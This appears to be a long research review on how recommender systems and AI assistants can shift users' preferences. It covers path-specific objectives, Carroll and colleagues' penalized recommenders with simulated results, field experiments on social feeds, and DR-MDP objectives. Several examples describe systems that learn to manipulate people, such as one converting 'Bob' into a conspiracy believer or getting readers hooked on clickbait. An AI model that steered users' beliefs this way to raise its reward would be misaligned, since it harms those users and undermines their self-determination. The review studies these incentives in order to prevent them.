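The objective depends on the last row, but the system's data contain only the first two rows. Two explanations fit those data equally well. If players buy the mace because they rank it higher, the missing entry is "sword", and the objective works as intended. If they buy it because they have learned to use it, the missing entry is "mace", and the system keeps choosing the opponent with the mace. When the second explanation is false, the system has made players' skills a proxy for the ranking it was supposed to ignore. It then behaves as if it were deliberately changing the ranking, even though the designers' diagram contains no incentive to do so.

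Armstrong and Gorman argue that this will generally happen when a protected variable and an unprotected one carry information about each other. A system that can't observe the ranking will still learn that manipulative matches lead to certain skills and to high spending. Letting it observe the ranking, and then fixing the ranking at its original value, may weaken that association, but there is no general reason to expect the association to disappear.

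This last step is the easiest to challenge, because it depends on the data. If the game also taught some players to use the mace in a tutorial, without a humiliating defeat, the system could learn what people buy when their skills change but their ranking doesn't. Armstrong and Gorman accept that a system with enough data could estimate the missing entry, but they worry about whose behaviour it would learn from. The only player who loses to a mace without changing their ranking might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then treat everyone like that artist.

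Holtman suggests protecting the player's skills as well as the ranking. Designers could also protect any other proxy they identify, but each addition makes the system worse at selling weapons. Holtman points out that anyone who wanted to protect every such proxy could more easily choose opponents at random.

### When removing the incentive is enough

Removing the incentive is worthwhile even if side effects remain. An ordinary recommender can gain from any change in its users that brings clicks. A path-specific recommender changes users only through posts it would have chosen anyway. With the mixed audience described earlier, removing the incentive reduces the share of agitated users from 100 to 40 percent.

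This may be enough to protect people if their preferences are stable and the system has harmless options. As Holtman notes, it can't help if every available post changes opinions, because any choice would then influence people. If the system learns its objective from data, the data must also show what happens when the protected state changes separately from its proxies.

The choice of method also depends on whether the designers object to manipulation or to the change itself. Carey recommends a path-specific objective when designers worry that a recommender will change people's preferences on purpose. But if political content creators are drawing users towards extremism and the designers want the recommender to resist them, removing the recommender's own incentive to change preferences would not reduce the creators' influence. Carey thinks an impact measure, which penalizes distance from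 a baseline, is more suitable in that case. The penalty would encourage the recommender to suppress extremist content, but it would do so by creating an incentive to control what users believe.

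## Estimating and penalizing preference shifts in recommender systems

A penalty on changes in people's preferences needs an estimate of how large those changes are, preferably before the system reaches any real users. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to make that estimate and train against it. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn from past slates (the lists of items a recommender shows) and clicks how users' preferences move.
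2. Simulate how users would develop under a new recommender.
3. Compare the result with one or more "safe shifts", courses of change that the designers trust.
4. Train the new recommender on simulated users, with the difference as a penalty.

Designers who use this method don't have to decide which changes in preferences are good. They treat any change far from the trusted ones as suspect, and accept that they will penalize some harmless recommenders too.

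### Learning how preferences move

The model represents a user's preferences as a vector u and each item as a vector x. The item's value to the user is the dot product x·u. If all vectors have length one, this value is the cosine of the angle between x and u, so it is 1 for an item that points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 for an item at right angles to them, and −1 for an item that points the opposite way.

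*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains that a modeller can take a rule for how preferences change from earlier research on opinions or psychology, or learn one from data. Krueger and colleagues used a fixed rule in their simulated news feed. Carroll and colleagues learn the rule by training a neural network that takes a user's history of slates and choices and estimates a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step.

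Nobody can check that estimate directly, because the records don't contain preferences. The researchers therefore pass it through a choice model, a formula for the probability that a user with given preferences picks each item on a slate. They adjust the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. They use the logit model, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to e^(β x·u). The number β sets how consistently users pick what they like. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the item on the slate they like most.

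To simulate a user under a new recommender, the network estimates the user's preferences, the recommender produces a slate, and the network draws a choice from it. The slate and choice join the user's history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences at each later step. A new recommender will produce histories unlike any in the data, so the method should work better if the platform has records from several quite different recommenders.

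Existing users are harder to deal with because earlier recommenders have already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

### Two safe shifts

The simpler of the two safe shifts is no change from the user's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude, since people's preferences change even without a recommender.

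Their other safe shift is the natural preference shift. Ideally, this would be how preferences develop in a user who knew about all the available content and fully controlled their own development. No such user exists, so the researchers substitute a user who gets random recommendations. A random recommender doesn't respond to clicks, so it can't steer anyone towards a particular taste. It also doesn't mislead users about what content exists by showing them a narrow selection.

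Some further support for this choice comes from *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper that models people who learn what they value from what they consume. In the model, people learn more when their experiences vary in many ways. For example, a listener who hears jazz only on the piano can't tell whether they like jazz or pianos. Random slates tend to break up such pairings.

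But random slates show each kind of content only as often as it occurs in the catalogue. If one song in ten thousand is Bulgarian choral music, a listener who would love it will probably never hear any. A recommender that introduced them to it would count as causing an unnatural shift, even though the listener may only have discovered a taste they already had.

### The distance and the penalty

For a recommender with policy π, let x_t be the item the user picks at step t, u_t the user's preferences at that step, and u_t^safe the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. The distance between the two courses is

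D = Σ E[ x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe ],

where the sum runs over all steps. Suppose a recommender has moved a user from 130 degrees to 80 degrees, and the user picks an item at 80 degrees. The item is worth cos 0° = 1 to the user now. To the same user at 130 degrees it would have been worth cos 50°, or about 0.64. With starting preferences as the safe shift, this step adds about 0.36 to the distance.

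This distance measures how much better the user's choices suit their current preferences than the preferences they would otherwise have had. It can therefore be zero or negative even when preferences have moved. If the same user picks an item at 105 degrees, halfway between the old preferences and the new, the item is worth 0.91 under both, so the step adds nothing. If they pick an item at 130 degrees, the step adds −0.36. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could easily substitute another measure.

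The penalized objective combines three totals. R is the value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences, which the researchers call engagement. S₀ is the value of the same items under the starting preferences, and Sₙ is their value under the natural ones. With penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂, the objective is

R − ν₁(R − S₀) − ν₂(R − Sₙ) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)R + ν₁S₀ + ν₂Sₙ.

If the weights ν₁ and ν₂ are both one third, as in the version the researchers tested, the recommender in effect maximizes R + S₀ + Sₙ. If the weights added up to more than 1, however, R would count negatively, and the recommender would score higher if users valued their choices less.

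Like other penalties on influence, this one gives the recommender an incentive to keep users near the baseline, because S₀ and Sₙ depend on what users pick. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that acts to keep preferences static, and they hedge by combining several imperfect standards.

### The simulated experiment

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. These preferences are points on a circle, and all the users start near 130 degrees. The users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, as in a model from economics. The researchers also made users choose more consistently if their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees. A recommender gets more engagement from consistent users, so it can increase engagement by moving users towards those two points. The experiment therefore shows what happens when manipulation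 increases engagement, but not how often it does so on real platforms.

The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long, from a mixture of recommenders. The researchers used 7,500 to train the user model and 2,500 to check it. They then compared myopic recommenders, which maximize their score one step at a time, with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to maximize the total over many steps. In the first comparison they left the learned user model aside, and trained and scored every recommender on the true simulated users. These are the average totals over 1,000 runs:

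| | Myopic | RL | Penalized myopic | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (R) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under starting preferences (S₀) | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences (Sₙ) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized RL got the most engagement and drove users' preferences into one small region of the circle. The items its users picked would have had negative value to them if their preferences had developed under random recommendations. Adding the penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05.

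That increase in the sum shows that the training worked, but not that the sum is a good measure of harm, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize it. The two unpenalized recommenders provide a fairer test, since neither was trained on the sum. RL scores lower on it than the myopic recommender, and plots of the users' preferences show that RL did move them further. This confirms only that the sum can detect large departures from the trusted courses. The simulation can't establish whether a user is worse off at 80 degrees than at 130.

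The penalty also reduces engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but penalized RL got 30 percent less engagement than unpenalized RL, and less than even the unpenalized myopic recommender. A company might prefer the penalized myopic recommender, which beat the unpenalized one on all four measures, but its success may not carry over to other settings. The researchers call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because it pursues the penalized objective without planning ahead.

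Under penalized RL, users' choices were worth 5.28 under their current preferences but would have been worth 6.21 under their starting preferences, a distance of −0.93. On average, these users picked items that suited their old preferences better than their current ones. The formula rewards this, but a user whose tastes had changed for good reasons might find such a feed out of date.

### When the user model is learned

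A real platform can't look up its users' true preferences, so it would have to train and evaluate recommenders with the learned user model. The researchers tested this too. They trained two RL recommenders on users simulated by the learned model, then compared the model's estimates of their scores with the true scores:

| | Unpenalized, estimated | Unpenalized, true | Penalized, estimated | Penalized, true |
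|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| Value under starting preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| Value under natural preferences | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The model's estimated score for the unpenalized recommender is 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36. The engagement estimate is almost exactly right. Nearly all of the error comes from estimating how users would value their choices under their natural preferences, the ones they would have developed under random recommendations. The model predicts a positive value, but the true value is negative.

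This pattern is worrying because a platform can partly check only one of the three measures, engagement, by comparing predicted clicks with real ones. The model could predict clicks very well and still badly misestimate how far users had moved from their natural course. It did reproduce the average course of new users under random recommendations, so the difficulty is probably in estimating what would have happened to users whom another recommender had already influenced.

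The model still correctly rates the penalized recommender far above the unpenalized one, which may be enough to choose between two very different designs. It is less useful for designs of similar quality. When the researchers also included the recommenders trained on the true users, the model put the two penalized ones in the wrong order (14.87 and 15.15, against true scores of 16.05 and 15.52). A regulator also could not rely on a fixed threshold. If the minimum acceptable sum were 5, the unpenalized recommender would pass on the model's estimate but fail on the true score. A more capable optimizer might find recommenders that the model overrates even more.

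### The assumed choice model

All these estimates depend on the choice model. Suppose a user offered one sports story and one political story picks sport 73 percent of the time in January and 88 percent in June. In the logit model, the odds depend on β multiplied by the difference in value between the two stories, and this product has doubled from 1 to 2. Either the user's preference for sport has shifted and is now twice as strong, or the preference is the same and the user now chooses more consistently. The clicks are identical in both cases.

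Carroll and colleagues think some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, and acknowledge that different estimates of preferences can imply the same choices. They also tested the method with a partly wrong choice model. The estimates of preferences remained fairly accurate, but the predictions of choices got worse, so designers could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. Comparing models wouldn't help with the sports fan, though, because both explanations predict the same clicks.

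Even the number of items on a slate can produce a false preference shift. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, compare the logit with another standard model, the exponomial, in which weak options lose proportionally more when a competitor appears. In their example, both models predict that a user choosing between two items picks the better one 88.1 percent of the time and the worse one 11.9 percent. When a third item joins them, the models disagree:

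| | Best item | Worst item | Added item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| Exponomial | 70.2% | 5.3% | 24.5% |

Suppose users follow the exponomial model, but the platform assumes they follow the logit. If the platform started showing three items instead of two, it would calculate from the new clicks that the difference in value between the best and worst items had grown from 2.0 to about 2.6. It would then penalize the recommender for a change in preferences that never happened.

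Krause and Oosterhuis developed a method that learns the choice model and the preferences together. On synthetic data it inferred preferences reliably whichever choice model had generated the clicks, while methods built on a particular choice model did well only when that model was the right one. The new method requires the random part of a user's choice to be independent across items. That rules out, for example, a user who is sometimes in the mood for comedy and then finds every comedy more attractive.

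Asking users what they want would provide a check that doesn't depend on clicks, but it is unclear which source to believe when the two disagree. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audited a news recommender by comparing the topics that 698 users said they preferred with what they saw and clicked. Their clicks covered a much narrower range of topics than the articles they were shown. The logged recommendations only partly explained the clicks, and the logs omitted some of what users saw. Incomplete logs are a problem for any method that learns from slates, because a choice model requires data on which items a user passed over.

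### A lasting change in behaviour

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment that shows how easily a change in the recommender can look like a change in its users. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed, so the boost affected at most one video per user. In a sample of 100,000 of these users, about 18 percent received a reminder, compared with 2 percent in a sample of 100,000 others.

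The campaign backfired. During the campaign week, the boosted group used the app 14.75 percent more at night than the other group, and 2.18 percent more overall. The overall effect faded after six weeks, but night-time use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think that the celebrity videos mainly changed the recommender, rather than giving people a taste for celebrities or late-night viewing. When people watched the videos, the system gained data about interests that its recommendations had underserved, and it adjusted their feeds. To test this, the researchers separated what the system recommended from the share of recommended videos that people played. Recommendations increased most in categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content, such as games and anime. The share played rose in almost every category, with no clear link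 to celebrities. We would expect such a link if the videos had worked as advertisements for celebrity content.

Still, the share played rose, either because the system was choosing better videos within each category or because people had become keener to watch whatever it offered. The authors favour the first explanation, partly because the campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, but they accept that they can't fully exclude the second. The same ambiguity would affect Carroll and colleagues' method. It accounts for which items were on the slate, but if it describes those items too coarsely, better selection will look like stronger preferences.

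### Feed experiments that measured attitudes

Three recent randomized experiments both surveyed users' attitudes and tracked their behaviour. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week in 2024. Some saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw more. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months around the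 2024 election. The alternative rankings favoured content such as constructive posts, posts with appeal across party lines, and credible news.

In the results below, "s.d." means standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Degrees are points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rated their feelings towards a political party.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Behaviour | Attitudes |
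|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to algorithmic | Engagement up 0.14 s.d. | Views on policy and current news 0.12 s.d. more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | No significant change | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | No significant change | 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party |
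| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, combined | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Gap between feelings towards own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

The X experiment suggests that removing a recommender may not return users to their natural course. Turning the algorithm on led people to follow conservative activists, and people who switched to the chronological feed kept following the same accounts as before. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views, and why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram that also turned the algorithm off found none. They can't be certain, because users had chosen their original feeds, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

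This persistence also matters for proposals that rely on users to protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less often when their opinions drift too far from where they started. In the model, a person who stops clicking is pulled back towards their original opinion, though friends still influence them. Clicking less may work less well if a person's earlier clicks continue to determine what they see, as they do on X.

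In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, attitudes changed without any clear change in behaviour, so a platform that monitored only clicks might have missed the effect. Behaviour may also have changed in ways the study was too small to confirm. For instance, the group that saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07 percent of posts, while its control group reshared 0.52 percent. The reranking also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions.

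The alternative rankings had smaller effects. They reduced a combined index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no significant effect on several other outcomes, including well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence.

Survey answers are closer to preferences than clicks are, though they have errors too, and some of these questions asked about beliefs or feelings instead of wants. Surveys could still help test a learned user model. A platform could have the model predict how attitudes will differ between two feeds, assign users to the feeds at random, and then survey them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 1,100 people in each group. For 0.027 standard deviations, it needs more than 20,000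 in each, although surveying people beforehand reduces both numbers. To measure natural preference shifts, the platform would have to give one group random recommendations, which none of the three experiments did.

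## Which preferences should judge the influence

An exact measurement of how far a platform had shifted someone's preferences would not show whether the shift was wrong. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order her fast food. In a second version, the assistant has learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. The earlier and later Alice could agree on how much she had changed and still disagree about whether the assistant had helped her.

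### Normative ambiguity

A DR-MDP makes this disagreement precise. It adds a set Θ of cognitive states to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with its own reward function R_θ. Its transition function gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state. Any R_θ can score any step, even one where the person is in a different cognitive state, just as a sober person can have firm views about what a barman should serve them when they are drunk.

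A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if no other policy has a higher expected total of R_θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

Bob's case, in which a system can turn him into a believer in conspiracy theories, is ambiguous in this sense:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
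|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Altered Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

If the system shows Bob the theories, he has the altered view at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to the original one. Original Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them, while altered Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing them.

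Now suppose the system's objective is Bob's satisfaction at each moment, and Bob starts with his original view. Over one step, doing nothing scores 10 and influencing him scores −100. Over two steps, the totals are 20 and 0. Over three, they are 30 and 100, so a system that plans three steps ahead turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Designers who treat θ as part of the state of the world and use an ordinary Markov decision process still have to decide which θ scores each step, and using the current one brings back the problem of Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designers have chosen a way to score whole histories, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, so the hard part is choosing how to score them.

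### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight such choices. Two more of its examples help to separate them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it unless an assistant motivates him, and once he is a poet he hates it. The other example is the site that can serve news or clickbait. Suppose that a trusting reader scores clickbait at 3 and news at 2, that clickbait leaves the reader permanently disillusioned, and that a disillusioned reader scores clickbait at 0 and news at 1. (These numbers are invented, but they lead to the same choices as the paper's.)

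The last three columns show what the best policy does when Bob starts with his original view and the system has at least three steps:

| Objective | Whose view scores each step | Bob | Derek | News site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's view at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The view the person ends up with | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | News |
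| Initial | The view the person started with | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | The view the person would have had at that step without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | As for real-time, but the system may not alter the course of the person's views | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | The current view, with no thought for later steps | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait at the first step, then news once the reader is disillusioned |
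| Privileged | One view that the designers consider correct | Depends on the view | Depends on the view | Depends on the view |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Every view separately, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Real-time reward rests on the idea that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommenders that learn to maximize clicks over time in effect use this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The argument that the system was right to convert Bob because he is more satisfied afterward depends on comparing the original Bob's numbers with the altered Bob's. If the altered Bob reported 10 and −10 instead of 100 and −100, he would still want the theories just as consistently, but the objective would never favor converting him.

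Influencing a person can produce more real-time reward than inaction even if the person prefers inaction in every view they might hold. Suppose they score inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one view, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both. Over three steps, constant inaction yields 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing the person twice and then doing nothing yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influence moves them into the second view, where the scores are higher.

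Final reward relies on hindsight, which is often better informed. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge answers after reading them. Final reward gives a system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because a person's earlier preferences never count. A single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100 in hindsight, whereas an unconverted Bob would have scored inaction at 10.

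An assistant scored by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Derek initially considers being a poet the best outcome, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Becoming a poet changes his preferences, and he then scores every step at −10, but those scores don't count because the assistant is still judged by his initial preferences.

The same thing can happen when nobody has mistaken their own ambitions. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than his target. His target is two, so he drinks one, and he scores this at −1. If an assistant frightens him about dehydration until his target is three, he drinks two. This scores 0 by his original preferences, a perfect result, but −5 by his new ones, because he still misses his target and now worries about it.

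Natural-shift reward allows for people's growth, so it avoids the reward lock-in that the initial objective can cause. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, a system optimizing it shows him conspiracy content once and then stops, because by the second step he would have recovered if left alone. This reward doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. Carroll and colleagues used a version of this standard in the penalty they tested on simulated recommenders in 2022.

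Constrained real-time reward applies the ban on all influence described earlier and ranks the remaining policies by real-time reward, so it also rules out good tutoring. Myopic reward removes the gain from future changes, but clickbait can still be worthwhile for its immediate reward alone.

Privileged reward would work if the designers knew which view was correct. One candidate is the view a person would hold if they knew more and thought faster, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a target for AI. But nobody can put a person into that state and ask them. A sincere choice can also go wrong. Designers who privileged Derek's lifelong ambition, for example, would make him miserable.

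### How far ahead the system plans

Bob's conversion takes three steps to pay off, which suggests that designers could prevent such influence by making systems plan less far ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this idea up to a point. It covers finite, deterministic worlds in which the person has two possible views and one action switches them permanently from the first to the second. Let r̄ be the long-run average of the real-time reward per step. If

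r̄(a policy after the switch) − r̄(the best policy that never switches) > ε

for some positive ε, then every optimal policy with a long enough horizon makes the switch.

This is because the loss from making the switch is fixed while the gain keeps growing. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, since he recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic is the same. Converting him loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so the system comes out ahead at the third. The theorem applies whether or not the influence is bad, so it also covers a teacher whose pupils suffer through the first lessons and enjoy the rest.

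A short horizon can also be worse than a long one. With the invented scores, a news site that plans one step ahead shows clickbait, which scores 3, rather than news, which scores 2. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 4, while news followed by clickbait earns 5. A site that plans two steps ahead and replans after each step therefore always shows news, because each new plan puts clickbait second. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

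Lengthening the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. With a longer horizon, a recommender might stop using clickbait, which loses readers' trust, but start getting readers addicted, which takes longer. Lengthening the horizon can also introduce an influence and then remove it. In one constructed example, influencing someone loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving them alone earns 1 point per step. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. No horizon prevents every kind of influence, so designers would have to know which kinds they were worried about.

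Developers may also not know how far ahead their system plans. Suppose a recommender picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its developers keep retraining it on the results. It picks only one video at a time, but its predictions include the effects of its own later choices. Each round of retraining improves the predictions, which improves the policy. If the predictions become accurate enough, the policy will match that of a system that plans the whole session. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a recommender probably plans, in effect, as far ahead as the longest-term measure it predicts. They add that prediction errors, changes in the audience and later filtering of the results all weaken the argument in practice.

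### One model, two stories

Diana, the tired woman whose training app nudges her to exercise, has the same scores as Bob, so every entry for Bob in the table of objectives also applies to her. An objective that protects him also keeps the app from getting her to exercise. The only exception is privileged reward, which lets the designers favour original Bob and energetic Diana. They base that choice on the two people's stories, which the model doesn't contain.

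Carroll and colleagues argue that if a system might face either story, any single formula will treat one of them wrongly. This assumes that the app should nudge Diana. Someone who thinks it should respect her refusal even though she is tired could apply one rule to both cases. A third story makes it harder to apply that rule throughout. A child hates reading lessons and scores them at −100, but after learning to read, scores them at 100 and would be appalled to have gone without. The scores are the same as in Bob's story, but few people would want the child's first view to settle the matter.

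The more serious objection is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the stories. A richer model could record whether the system told the truth, or whether the person could have stopped. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on such omissions, but doubt that designers could in practice include everything relevant. The claim is therefore best read as a limit on models that contain only states, actions and scores. Adding variables would distinguish Bob's case from the child's, but someone would first have to decide which differences matter morally.

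Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, trace the problem to preference orderings, which contain no reasons. Someone who puts their career before their relationships has the same ordering whether they are ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Even society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste if a model records only what people preferred before and after. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes that models represent values together with their justifications, so that a new value can count as an improvement if, for example, it corrects an error or omission in the old one. The paper acknowledges that this work is still mostly theoretical. The approach would also have to deal with people who sincerely give reasons that a system has planted.

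It is hard to tell from people's choices alone what kind of change lies behind them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions, each with 60 comparisons, some repeated. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the question was hard. Some seemed to be answering partly at random. Others considered fewer factors as the sessions went on, which may mean they had worked out what mattered or were tired. If an AI adviser had talked to them between sessions, the same answers could have looked like the result of moral education or of manipulation.

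### Changing selves and legitimate change

Philosophers asked how to choose for a changing self before AI researchers did. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarizes two of their arguments. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences change a person's values substantially, and Richard Pettigrew argued in 2019 that a rational choice should combine the values of past, present and future selves, with a weight for each. Paul's standard example is becoming a parent. People cannot fully know beforehand what parenthood will be like or what they will care about afterwards, so requiring every change to be acceptable under their original preferences would leave the decision to someone who lacks important information. An assistant that learns only from a user's history gives future selves no weight. In the 2026 paper's simulations, anchoring more strongly to past preferences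 consistently made the population worse off.

Pettigrew's proposal, applied to Bob, gives his original view the weight w and his altered view 1 − w. Each step of influence is then worth −100w + 100(1 − w), and each step of inaction 10w − 100(1 − w). Influence scores higher if w is less than about 0.65, so Bob's original view must have almost two thirds of the weight to prevent his conversion, even though altered Bob will never exist unless the system creates him. If altered Bob counts only in the future where he exists, inaction is worth 10 per step and the threshold falls to 0.45.

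Weights make the compromise explicit, but they don't justify counting altered Bob for less than a child who has learned to read. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann judges a change in values by how it came about. She argues that AI systems must neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing legitimately. She treats legitimacy as a matter of procedure, as it is for political institutions. It depends mainly on self-determination, which includes the person's ability to slow, stop or redirect the change while it is happening. Someone who suspects there is more to jazz than they can hear, and keeps going to concerts until they love it, has changed legitimately, unlike someone who comes to love it through a cult's coercive persuasion. A listener whose recommender has gradually filled their feed with jazz is somewhere in between.

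An experimenter can test this criterion causally by setting the value of the person's wish to "stop" partway through and checking whether the change stops. The earlier test of the standby assistant similarly set a subscriber's leaning to "cancel". The DR-MDP of Bob has no variable for such a wish, which is one reason it can't distinguish him from a willing student.

The test gives the wrong answer for some changes. Nobody can stop halfway through becoming a parent, and a treatment for depression may work only if the patient continues through weeks when they would rather give up. A system could also pass the test by leaving the stop button in place and making sure nobody wanted to press it, so the experimenter has to set the wish to stop directly instead of waiting for it to arise. The test would also forbid making everyone peaceful overnight without their involvement, however good the result.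 Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and does not claim that it covers every case.

People also have opinions about their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which concern what one's preferences are or will be, from preference-change preferences, which concern how they form. A person may want to lose their sexist instincts but object to losing them through subliminal messages. Carroll and colleagues note that a DR-MDP can express such attitudes only indirectly, and suggest using a reward function that scores transitions between cognitive states.

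That addition would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Suppose tired Diana gives 200 points to becoming energetic, and original Bob gives −200 to becoming a conspiracy theorist. By their initial views, one step of influence is now worth 100 to Diana and −300 to Bob, while inaction is still worth 10 to both. Charlie could likewise object to becoming anxious, which his original score for drinking two units did not include.

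But meta-preferences can change too, and altered Bob may be glad that he changed. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also question the usual remedy of asking what someone would want after calm, informed reflection. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and using calm reflection as the standard assumes that they are wrong.

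### Unambiguous desirability and non-obstruction

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing a judge by giving every view a veto. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. Among these policies, the system picks one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other would be better by one view without being worse by another. The rule never compares one view's numbers with another's, so altered Bob can't win by exaggerating.

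The rule permits some influence. Suppose someone can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, so the case is normatively ambiguous, but every version of the person agrees that staying stuck would be worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career. In most of the paper's examples, however, any change is objectionable from some view, so the system does nothing beyond its default. Even views that only a manipulative system would produce can block an action. Original Bob might welcome a reminder to check his sources, but if altered Bob would hate it, the system can't send it.

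Charlie's case shows that the rule can also be too permissive. Under the rule, frightening him is unambiguously desirable, because drinking two units is better than drinking one according to every set of preferences he could have. The anxiety lowers the frightened Charlie's scores for all outcomes equally, so it doesn't count against frightening him under any of those preferences. The rule only checks whether all his possible preferences agree about the outcomes, so it misses harm that lies in the change of preferences itself.

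The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a related condition, non-obstruction, in 2020. It considers a set of goals that a person might have, and compares how well the person could achieve each one with the AI switched on and with it switched off. Let V_P be the expected achievement of goal P by a person who is trying to achieve it. The AI is non-obstructive if

V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off) for every goal P in the set.

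Both conditions compare outcomes with and without a system, and require that the system not make things worse according to any goal or view. Unambiguous desirability uses every view to evaluate the same events, the ones that would actually follow. Non-obstruction considers what would happen if a person had a different goal and acted on it, so the events can differ from goal to goal.

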